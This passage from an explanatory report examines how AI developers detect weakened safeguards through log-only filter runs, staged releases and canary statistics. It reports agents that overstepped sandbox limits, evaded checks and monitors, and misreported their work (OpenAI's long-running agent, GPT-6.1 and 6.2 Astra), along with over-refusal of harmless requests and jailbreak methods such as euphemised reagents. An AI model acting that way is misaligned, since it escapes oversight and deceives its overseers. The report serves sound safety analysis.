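| Total | 6,000 | 9,994,000 | 10,000,000 |

The new filter would block 40% fewer conversations. To learn whether that is an improvement, someone has to read some of the conversations on which the two filters disagree. Switching filters changes nothing for the other conversations, so they can't affect which filter is better. Here the filters disagree on 8,000 conversations, less than 0.1% of the total.

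Suppose reviewers read 200 random conversations from each of the two disagreement cells. They find 10 harmful ones (5%) among the newly allowed, which implies about 300 in the whole cell, and 60 (30%) among the newly blocked, which implies about 600. The new filter would therefore stop about 300 more harmful conversations than the old one. It would also block 4,300 fewer harmless ones, because it frees 5,700 and newly blocks 1,400. With samples of this size, the gain of 300 could plausibly be anything from about 80 to 520, so the new filter probably does stop more harmful conversations.

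If the reviewers had instead found 40 harmful conversations among the 200 newly allowed ones, the estimate for that cell would be 1,200, and the new filter would newly allow 600 more harmful conversations than it newly blocked. That would be a safeguard regression, even though the number of blocks would have fallen by the same 40%.

Reviewers shouldn't choose between the old and new filters on the net figure alone. If the 600 newly blocked conversations contain insults and the 300 newly allowed ones contain instructions for making a nerve agent, the new filter is worse. Attackers will also repeat any kind of request that the new filter allows, so reviewers should record what the newly allowed conversations have in common as well as how many are harmful.

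### Attacks that both filters pass

The largest cell contains the 9,988,000 conversations that both filters passed, and nobody has labelled the attacks among them. Suppose that 3,000 of the 4,000 conversations blocked by both filters were harmful. The new filter then catches 3,600 harmful conversations in all, which is 90% of the total if both filters missed only 100 others, but about 40% if both missed 5,000. Reviewers could read 1,000 random conversations from this cell and still not know which estimate is closer, because even with 5,000 missed, a sample of that size would contain only 0.5 harmful conversations on average.

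Log-only operation measures false alarms much better than missed attacks. False alarms are all among the flagged conversations, which are few enough to read or sample heavily. Missed attacks are scattered among millions of conversations that neither filter flagged, and attackers may have disguised them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes testers who got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". Others split a harmful request into pieces, scattered them through computer code, and asked the model to reassemble and answer it. A reviewer skimming such conversations could easily miss the attacks too.

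Disagreements between filters can reveal some missed attacks, but only if the filters differ enough to make different mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared three filters on about 7,000 exchanges in which red teamers had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two were language models trained for the task, and the third was a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the numbers the protected model computes internally as it reads and writes. The two language models' scores on the attacks were more similar to each other than the probe's scores were to the larger model's, even though all three filters were trained on the same kind of data. An operator could therefore log the results of a third filter of a different type alongside those of the old and new ones, and have reviewers read what only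 the third one flags.

The same experiment shows a way to compare filters fairly. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted each filter to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the public collection of chats, then measured how many of the labelled attacks got past it. A filter couldn't score well just by flagging more, because they all flagged the same share of ordinary conversations. To make the test harder, the researchers used only attacks by people whose work hadn't been used to train the filters. The attacks were still old, though, so the method has the same weakness as replaying recorded attacks on a new model.

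### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has published results from a log-only run of a filter that now protects one of its models. Constitutional Classifiers are filters meant to stop models from helping with weapons of mass destruction. Their developers write a list of rules, called a constitution, and use it to generate artificial training examples of allowed and forbidden text. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had one filter for the user's requests and another for the model's answers. A harmful answer worded as if it were about food flavorings looks harmless to a filter that can't see the request, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with one that reads the request and answer together.

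The final system works in two stages. A linear probe checks every exchange while the model is writing, which takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the numbers the probe uses. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a second filter, made by further training Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. The system then decides whether to block based on a weighted average of the two scores, with 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the second filter. A high probe score alone only triggers the second filter, so engineers can make the probe oversensitive without annoying users.

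Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in what they call a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They don't give the number of queries. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second filter, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or one query in 2,000. They compare this with 0.38% for the 2025 system.

Anthropic presents the result as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries. The paper's 0.05% figure counts every query the filter flagged, including any it was right to flag. Engineers can therefore tell, without reading the flagged queries, that false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic. They can't use the flag rate to limit how many attacks the filter might have missed.

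The comparison with 0.38% probably makes the improvement look larger than it was. Anthropic also measured its own implementation of the earlier design, and that flagged only 0.073% of production traffic. Against this figure, the flag rate fell by about a third. The paper gives results for two intermediate versions as well:

| System | Production traffic flagged | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 red-team queries |
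|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate filters | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Single filter reading both sides | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two stages, without the probe | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Final system, with the probe | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The single filter flagged about half as much traffic as the earlier design, and attackers found about half as many weaknesses in it. The final system flagged more than either intermediate version, yet attackers found the fewest weaknesses in it. A reader could not tell from the flag rates in the middle column alone which filter was hardest to beat. Those rates come from each system's first week on production traffic, so changes in what users asked may explain part of the differences.

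The figures in the last column come from separate red-teaming. Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single attack method that works on many forbidden questions. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, meaning a method that got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. That method took 30 hours to find, and no method worked on all eight questions.

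This is much better evidence about missed attacks than the shadow deployment could provide, but one discovery is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be five times higher, which would make the final system no stronger than the earlier design. But Anthropic gave testers of the last two systems extra help, in the form of sample questions and the grading criteria, so the comparison with the older systems may understate the progress.

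The red-teaming also showed that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks, however good the filter is. A log-only run on live traffic can reveal some of these bugs, but not a fault in the blocking step, because the run never uses that step. After turning on blocking, engineers still need to send requests that the filter should block and check that it blocks them.

### False alarms depend on the traffic

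A log-only run measures false alarms only for the traffic it runs on. Two outside tests of Anthropic's models show how much the choice of traffic can matter. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models can simulate an environment in text. Anthropic's service refused 80.2% of the test's items for Claude Fable 5 but only 40.9% for its successor, Fable 5.1. On *EnigmaForge* (2026), which uses puzzles hidden in stories, the number of attempts blocked by Anthropic's filters rose from 206 of 600 with Fable 5 to 585 of 600 with Fable 5.1.

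The newer safeguards were half as strict in one test and nearly three times as strict in the other. Almost all the refusals in *GlobeBench* cited restrictions on cyber content, for which Anthropic had already introduced a new filter after Fable 5's suspension in June 2026. Neither test was meant to obtain anything dangerous, so most of these blocks were probably false alarms. Refusals also depended on presentation, since Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles presented in a formal style in *EnigmaForge* but accepted some presented as prose.

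An average over all traffic can hide differences between groups of customers. A filter that flags 0.05% of all queries might flag half the queries from a small group who write mostly about computer security. Before letting the filter block, operators should break down the results of a log-only run by product and type of customer. They should do the same with the newly allowed conversations, since a loss of protection may also be concentrated in one subject.

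### The August 2026 biology filter

Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology filter to lower the flag rate, and the change cut diversions to a less capable model by about 85%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions with the original filter in place. That filter must have diverted many students and patients, so most of what the new one lets through is presumably harmless. The drop in diversions doesn't show whether the new filter also lets through more harmful requests.

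Anthropic says it made several changes to the filter at once. The filter became better at telling harmless requests from *dual-use* ones, which could help with either research or building a weapon. Its rules now describe permitted uses in detail. Anthropic also moved the filter's boundary into what it calls the safety margin, a band of requests that are very probably harmless but blocked as a precaution. In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic explains that a wider margin gives greater confidence that the filter will catch harmful requests.

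The 85% reduction doesn't show whether the filter's better judgement makes up for the narrower margin. Suppose the old filter diverted 1,000 requests a day, including 20 from people who wanted help with a weapon, and the new filter diverts 150. The reduction is 85% whether those 150 include all 20 dangerous requests or none.

Anthropic offers two pieces of evidence that the retrained filter still catches harmful requests. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules, and it checked that the filter "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. "Generally" could mean 99% or 80% of the time, a difference that matters greatly when the requests are for help with biological weapons. The announcement gives no miss rate, no number of test requests, and no comparison of the old and new filters on the same attacks. It also describes no red-teaming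 of this filter, although Anthropic says it requires its filters to withstand jailbreaks.

Anthropic may well have stronger evidence that it hasn't published, perhaps because detailed results would help attackers. The filter still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and it isn't Fable 5's only protection. But outsiders have good evidence only that the change reduced the burden on users. They have little beyond the company's assurance that it didn't weaken the safeguard.

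Anthropic could provide better evidence without revealing how to beat the filter. It could report what share of a random sample of newly allowed requests its reviewers judged harmful, and the miss rates of both filters on the same set of labelled attacks. It went a little further for Fable 5.1 by addressing the two kinds of error separately. It said that the model's safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, and that it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. The second statement is more reassuring if the testers tried hard to find one.

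## Releasing first to staff and vetted users

Log-only operation works for a filter, but a new model has to hold conversations and carry out tasks, so people eventually have to use it. AI developers often choose the first users by trust instead of at random. They release the candidate to their own staff, then to volunteers or vetted organisations, and finally to the public.

Releasing first to staff and vetted users keeps a dangerous capability away from unvetted users while it's still uncertain whether the safeguards work, which a random canary can't do. But it makes the results harder to interpret. Early users differ from later ones in what they ask for and how often they attack the model, so the public is a poor control group for staff. Engineers can randomly assign staff to the old and new versions, or replay staff tasks on both, as OpenAI does with its employees' coding tasks.

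### What each group can reveal

Software companies use the term *dogfooding* for releasing a product to their own staff first. Staff are the easiest users to watch. An employer can record whole sessions, ask people what they wanted the model to do, and withdraw the model quickly. Staff also give agents long and awkward tasks that few tests include.

The main weakness of a staff release as a test of safeguards is that staff seldom attack the model. In the invented service described earlier, a 1% canary handles 100,000 conversations a day, including 100 attacks. A company whose 5,000 employees each hold 20 conversations a day would collect just as many conversations. But if employees attack a hundredth as often as the public, it would see only one attack a day. A rise in the attack success rate from 5% to 10% would then add one successful attack every 20 days, and the company could go months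 without noticing the change.

Staff also often run a different build, perhaps with an unfinished interface or another system prompt, so they may never encounter a fault in the public build. Staff use at Anthropic missed faults in its coding tool, Claude Code. The internal build can also have weaker safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, based on later tests, it believes its production safeguards would have prevented this. If so, the break-in, though serious, is weak evidence about the product customers were using.

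Volunteer testers are mostly enthusiasts. They use the product heavily and some try to break it for fun, so they probably reveal more about refusals than staff do. They are less likely to include children or people in a crisis, whom some safeguards exist to protect. Paying subscribers are similarly self-selected. In November 2026 OpenAI began releasing the chat version of GPT-6.2 to subscribers and business customers, with no date for free users, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. A subscription costs money and usually leaves a payment record, so this group probably contains fewer of the disposable accounts that suit attackers.

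Vetted organisations can supply experts who recognise when a technical answer is dangerous or wrong, and they quickly notice when a safeguard blocks legitimate work. But they have little reason to attack the safeguards, since they could lose access for misuse. Developers also often give them a version with fewer safeguards, because their work requires things that the public version refuses to do, and they can't test the safeguards that this version lacks.

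### OpenAI's pause of a long-running agent

The best-documented case of a release to staff revealing a weakened safeguard comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). OpenAI gave a limited number of staff monitored access to a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model behaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused internal use.

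Those tests had missed the effects of the new model's persistence. When earlier models met a barrier in their *sandbox*, the closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept looking for a way around. In one incident it got past the limits on outside access and published work that it had been told to share only inside the company. In another it evaded an automated check that had blocked it. OpenAI also found that checking single actions was not enough, because each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence produced a result no user would have approved.

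This was a safeguard regression, and unlike many published failures, it concerned security. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone had weakened the sandbox. The sandbox had a flaw that earlier models missed because they stopped searching too soon, and the new model found it after an hour. A change to the weights can therefore make a limit on tools less effective, even if engineers leave the limit alone. Short tests are unlikely to show this, since they end before the model has had time to search.

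After the pause, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user reviews it. Engineers tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The company then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention by the time of the disclosure several weeks later.

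OpenAI doesn't say how many users, incidents or replayed tasks there were, so outsiders can't estimate how often the model misbehaved or how much the monitor helped. Engineers had also designed the monitor after seeing these failures, so the replay favoured it. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, partly by chance and partly because the engineers could not rebuild each environment exactly.

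Some of what OpenAI describes as lessons from staff use may have come from giving a model longer and more realistic tests, which a company could do before any employee relies on it. The publishing incident, for example, happened in an internal evaluation, while the model was working on a public benchmark.

The incident also shows that a staff-only stage can affect people outside the company. The model found a faster way to train a small language model and posted it to a public competition. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other competitors had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. The post was harmless, unlike the break-in at Hugging Face. Restricting access to an agent limits who can instruct it, but only the sandbox and the monitors limit what it can reach.

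OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has since started requiring a model of that kind to pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use it.

Internal monitoring also helps only if someone can act on its alerts quickly. In September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to be offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

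### Claude Mythos 5 and Project Glasswing

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released it on 9 June 2026 together with Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive cybersecurity.

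The partners could learn how useful Mythos 5 was for finding and fixing software flaws. But their use of it could not test Fable 5's safeguards, because Mythos 5 lacked some of them and the public received Fable 5 on the same day, so Anthropic had to test the safeguards separately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before launch. None had found a universal jailbreak.

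A narrower weakness became known within three days of the launch. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and their report led to a government order and the suspension of both models. Anthropic considers the bypass minor because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

Researchers at Amazon, a vetted Glasswing partner, found this fault by trying to get around the safeguards of Fable 5, the public model. Ordinary defensive work with Mythos 5 would not have revealed it. A developer that wants its partners to find such faults should give them the version with the safeguards before launch and ask them to attack it.

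Anthropic again treated the two models differently when it restored access. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July with an additional filter. Mythos 5 returned only to US organisations the government had approved, while Anthropic negotiated over access for the other partners. That order makes sense for controlling misuse, since Mythos 5 is the more dangerous model to release. In its account, Anthropic doesn't mention requiring any finding from the partners' work before giving others access.

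### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with similar restrictions, but as one model with different levels of access. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" rating, which means that Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

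According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version of Astra helps with defensive tasks such as security code reviews but blocks requests to create exploits. A small group of "alpha testers" received the advanced abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, part of its Daybreak access programme.

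Several safeguards accompanied the release:

- OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more attacks. It refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk meet a stricter version of the model's behaviour, which refuses a wider range of requests.
- A monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions on every task that involves tools, and can stop the task. Users of ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task sent through the API simply ends.

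OpenAI also built a test from the Hugging Face incident, giving the models the hardest problems from the same evaluation and placing tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, although Astra is better than its predecessor at recognising tests.

OpenAI was less specific about what it wanted to learn before widening access. It did not name a measurement from the alpha testers that would decide when Daybreak Blue could open, or a result that would keep it closed. It expected the safeguards to interrupt legitimate work more often than it ultimately intended, and it planned to adjust them to reduce this. Early users are well suited to reporting such interruptions. But the testers' version presumably refused less than the public one, so their work was a poor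 test of the public version's refusals.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to widen access. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees sales to customers who want to prevent cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue. This creates an incentive to treat a trial that turns up few problems as a success, and a limit set in advance would help the company resist it.

Two and a half months later, OpenAI narrowed the most permissive access instead. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes its plans for GPT-6.2 Astra, under which only a smaller, separately approved group, Daybreak Red, would get fewer refusals on hacking requests at launch. OpenAI may have done this because of something in the earlier trial or because the new model is more capable.

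### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI handled the model in between, GPT-6.1 Astra, very differently. It had planned to release the model in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September after internal tests. The model was better at completing complex tasks and gave up less often, but it was more likely to exceed what the user had authorised without asking, and less accurate in reporting what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

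The regression resembles the long-running agent's, since a model that gives up less easily is both more useful and harder to keep within limits. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that balancing the two remains difficult. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause. OpenAI held its model back, whereas Google DeepMind had gone ahead with Gemini 2.5 Flash after judging its regression tolerable.

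The published accounts attribute this decision to internal tests, and none mentions a complaint from a vetted customer or an incident during staff use. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the company did not identify. The case is therefore good evidence that comparing a candidate with its baseline can stop a release, but no evidence about releasing first to staff and vetted users. Jain also said that the bar is particularly high for models released to users, which suggests that employees may work with models that OpenAI would not release.

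OpenAI released other models in the meantime, including the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. According to system card passages quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault. It has not published that model's results, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem it had fixed.

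The same card records that both GPT-6.2 models became less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse, but in thezvi's reading this only partly mitigated the regression. Outsiders rarely get to see a developer find a weakened safeguard and respond to it. OpenAI's summary doesn't say whether tests, staff or outside testers found the regression.

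### Limiting misuse and finding faults

Announcements of restricted releases often merge two purposes, limiting misuse and finding faults. A developer can limit misuse from the first day by giving access only to people it has vetted well, even if it learns nothing from them. Finding faults requires much more, because the early users must run the version that others will receive, they or hired testers must attack it, and someone must examine the results and have the power to delay the next stage.

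OpenAI often describes its approach as *iterative deployment*, releasing systems in steps and learning from their use. In 2025 Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, criticised a company post promoting this idea. According to Fortune (2025), he was concerned that the post tips OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His objection matters particularly for safeguards. A stage with hardly any attackers is unlikely to expose a fault, so a model that advances unless someone finds one will nearly always pass. Requiring the model to survive a set number of serious attacks before it advances means the developer has to arrange them.

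Good evidence, mainly from OpenAI's long-running agent, shows that staff stages can find faults. There is much less public evidence that releasing to vetted customers does so. Neither Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 nor OpenAI's announcement of Astra describes a weakened safeguard that partners found before a wider release. Partners may have found some, since companies have reasons not to publish such findings. Until a developer publishes an example, the case for vetted-customer programmes rests on limiting misuse.

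A staff stage without alerts is also becoming weaker evidence of safety, because monitors may miss more than they did with earlier models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at this in some tests. OpenAI has seen such evasion largely when it instructs the model to hide, and Astra broke fewer security restrictions overall.

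Real use can still show where test results are inaccurate. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* described a study of models that reason a lot about how they are being assessed. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what OpenAI expected. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production. This suggests that the test was useful for comparing a candidate with its baseline but overestimated how often either would misbehave with users. This is a single study by the developer, and it covers warnings that models encounter during ordinary work, not attacks.

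Most of what the public knows about internal stages comes from the companies, though outsiders may soon add to it. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is placing a team of six inside the company for four months. The team will examine OpenAI's claim that its models have not tried to undermine their safeguards during internal use, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that another assessor, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run.

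## How large a canary must be to reveal a weakened safeguard

A canary drawn at random from the public contains attackers in the same proportion as the whole service, unlike a release to staff or vetted customers, but they are still few. In the hypothetical service described earlier, a 1% canary handles 100,000 conversations a day, and about five attacks a day would succeed against the baseline or about ten against the weakened candidate. Counts this small vary by chance, so the operator needs to know how much data it takes to distinguish a real doubling from random variation.

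### A canary with no failures

Some harmful answers are so serious that the operator hopes never to see one. If the canary runs for a while and the grader finds none, that sets a limit on how common they can be.

Let *p* be the chance that a conversation contains such an answer. The chance that *n* conversations in a row contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, a clean result is surprising if its chance is below 5%. The largest *p* for which it would not be surprising therefore satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* conversations without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

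One clean day in the 1% canary therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 3 in 100,000. To show that it is probably below one in a million, the operator needs 3 million clean conversations, which takes a month. (Replay has a similar problem, and OpenAI puts the limit of its own method at about one in 200,000 messages.) In the invented service, a day with no ordinary harmful answers would be suspicious and could mean that the grader has stopped working, since even the baseline should produce about five.

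Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it also applies to subgroups, where the limits are much looser. If 2,000 of the canary's conversations are in Swahili and none contains a harmful answer, the rate in Swahili could still be 150 per 100,000, which is 30 times the baseline's average.

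*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because no adverse events were detected, and tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection was. In a canary, detection depends on the grader. If it recognises only half of the harmful answers, the limit doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. When Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, they made the more cautious assumption that their audit would be sure to notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample. With about 700,000 answers, they could rule out only new kinds more common than 2.9 per 100,000, whereas the rule of three would have given a limit of 0.4 per 100,000.

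### Comparing two rates

Most harms also occur at some low rate with the baseline, so the operator has to test whether the candidate's rate is higher. Suppose the candidate and a control group on the baseline handle the same number of conversations, and the expected number of harmful answers after one day is five for the baseline and ten for the candidate. For rare events, the count in each group typically varies by about the square root of its expected value. The expected difference is five, but its typical variation, called the *standard error*, is √(5 + 10), or almost four, so one day's data is too little to tell reliably whether the candidate is worse.

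To calculate how much data is enough, the operator first chooses how often to accept two kinds of mistake. At a two-sided *significance level* of 5%, the test wrongly reports a difference, in either direction, in 5% of cases where the versions are equally safe. This means ignoring any difference smaller than 1.960 standard errors. With a *power* of 80%, the test detects a real regression of the chosen size four times out of five. The expected difference then has to be another 0.842 standard errors above that line, because the observed difference will often fall short of the expected one. In total, the expected difference must be 2.802 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

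*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where

- *n* is the number of conversations needed in each group
- *p*₁ is the share of conversations with a harmful answer under the baseline
- *p*₂ is that share under the candidate, if the regression is as large as the one the operator wants to detect
- *z*₁ is 1.960, for a two-sided significance level of 5%
- *z*₂ is 0.842, for a power of 80%

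*Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, gives a slightly longer version, but for rates this low the result is the same.

In the invented service, *p*₁ is 0.00005 and *p*₂ is 0.0001. The first factor is 2.802², or 7.85, and the rest of the formula comes to about 60,000, so each group needs about 470,000 conversations. A 1% canary with an equal control group reaches that number in just under five days. By then the operator should expect about 24 harmful answers from the baseline and 47 from the candidate.

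Rates like these are realistic. In data from Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 gave disallowed answers about self-harm at a rate of 5 per 100,000 and about violence at a rate of 11 per 100,000. However, these figures count single answers and come mostly from ordinary users.

The size of the regression matters more than anything else in the formula:

| Harmful answers per 100,000 conversations (baseline: 5) | Conversations needed in each group | Time with a 1% canary |
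|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.6 million | 86 days |
| 7.5 | 1.6 million | 16 days |
| 10 | 470,000 | 5 days |
| 15 | 160,000 | 2 days |

An operator who stops after one day has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the doubling, so finding no significant difference by then is weak evidence that the change is safe.

A larger canary shortens the test to about a day if 5% of users are on the candidate and another 5% are in the control group. It exposes as many conversations to the candidate as the five-day version, so either way the candidate gives about 24 extra harmful answers before the operator learns of the regression. However, the larger canary leaves less time to stop if something goes badly wrong in the first hour. Enlarging only the control group adds no risk, because those users stay on the baseline. A control group four times the size of the canary cuts the time by about a quarter,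 but the operator has to pay for grading it.

### Mistakes by the grader

So far the calculation has assumed a perfect grader. Suppose instead that the grader catches every harmful answer but also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. Because nearly all conversations are harmless, it wrongly flags about 100 out of every 100,000, in addition to the five or ten that are harmful. The operator then has to detect a rise from about 105 flags to 110, rather than from five to ten.

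With these rates the formula gives about 6.7 million conversations per group, 14 times as many as before. A 1% canary would need 67 days, and many developers would have released another model by then.

Missed harmful answers weaken the comparison less than false alarms do. If the grader raises no false alarms but misses half the harmful answers under both versions, it records rates of 2.5 and 5 per 100,000, and the required sample only doubles, to about 940,000. However, if a new attack works partly by disguising the harmful content, the grader may miss nearly all of the extra harm.

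The operator can remove most false alarms by reviewing the flagged conversations. The two groups together produce about 1,100 of these in five days, few enough for a small team or a slower, more careful grader to check. If the reviewers sort them correctly, the required sample falls back to 470,000. The reviewers shouldn't know which version gave each answer, since someone who expects the new model to be safer may judge its answers more leniently.

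Testing each category of harm separately also increases the required sample. If an operator tests 20 independent categories at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, even if nothing has changed. The simplest correction is to test each category at 0.25%, which is 5% divided by 20. This raises the required sample to about 900,000 conversations for a category with the rates used here.

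### Assigning users, and users with many conversations

The formula compares the two versions fairly only if the operator assigns users to them at random. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes this kind of canary at Netflix, with users randomly assigned to the candidate or to a control group on the old version. A difference too large to be luck must then come from the software. If the canary instead consisted of users in one country, the operator might mistake a local surge in attacks for a weaker safeguard.

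The operator should randomly assign users, not single requests, to the candidate. If each request had a 1% chance of reaching the candidate, any attacker who sent a few hundred would almost certainly reach it. The assistant's behaviour might also change mid-conversation for ordinary users.

But assignment by user creates a statistical problem. The formula treats every conversation as independent, and conversations by the same person are not. Someone who has got one harmful answer is much more likely than average to get another. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required sample by the *design effect*,

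1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of conversations per user and *r* measures how alike one user's conversations are. For rare events, *r* has a simple approximate meaning. If it is 0.05, then once a user has received one harmful answer, each of that user's other conversations has about a 5% chance of containing one too.

Suppose the invented service has 2 million users who each hold five conversations a day. A 1% canary then contains 20,000 users. After five days each has held 25 conversations, and with *r* at 0.05 the design effect is 2.2. The canary's 500,000 conversations are therefore equivalent to about 230,000 independent ones, fewer than the 470,000 needed. Running the canary longer wouldn't be enough, because the extra conversations come from the same users and the total can't exceed the equivalent of 20,000 divided by 0.05, or 400,000 independent conversations. The operator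 would need to include slightly more than 2% of the service's users for a five-day test.

A simpler method is to count users instead of conversations and compare the share of users in each group who received at least one harmful answer. The formula then works without a correction, but a user who received one harmful answer counts the same as a user who received fifty.

### Automated canary analysis

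Software often compares the canary with the current version. Kaul and Phillips's *Introducing Kayenta* describes a free tool that Google and Netflix developed to do this. In their example, 1% of traffic goes to the canary, and the operator also starts a fresh copy of the current version as the control, because servers that have been running for weeks behave differently from new ones. Kayenta collects the measurements the operator chose, tests each one, and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. A high score lets the release continue, a middling one can send it to a person for approval, and a low one triggers a rollback.

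Kayenta works as part of Spinnaker, a tool for releasing software. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* explains the default test. For each measurement, Kayenta compares a series of values over time from each group using the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group's values tend to be higher than the other's. It reports a difference only if the test shows, at 98% confidence, that the difference is larger than a small tolerance. This avoids many false alarms, but a canary can pass because its data are noisy. In one of Spinnaker's examples, responses were 23% slower and the limit was 20%, yet the canary passed because the measurements varied too much.

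Harmful answers are far rarer than slow responses. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a three-hour canary and collecting at least 50 data points for each measurement. In three hours, the invented service's canary handles 12,500 conversations, and the operator should expect 0.6 harmful answers from the baseline or 1.25 from the weakened candidate. Recording a count every minute yields 180 data points, well over the minimum, but nearly all of them are zero. An example in AWS's *Use canary traffic shifting* is shorter still, sending traffic to 30% of the new version's capacity for ten minutes before switching everyone over. These settings are reasonable for detecting crashes. If the baseline fails one request in 1,000 and a faulty version fails one in five, a few dozen requests to each are enough to reveal the difference.

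Some of Kayenta's settings could also hide a weakened safeguard that the data would otherwise reveal:

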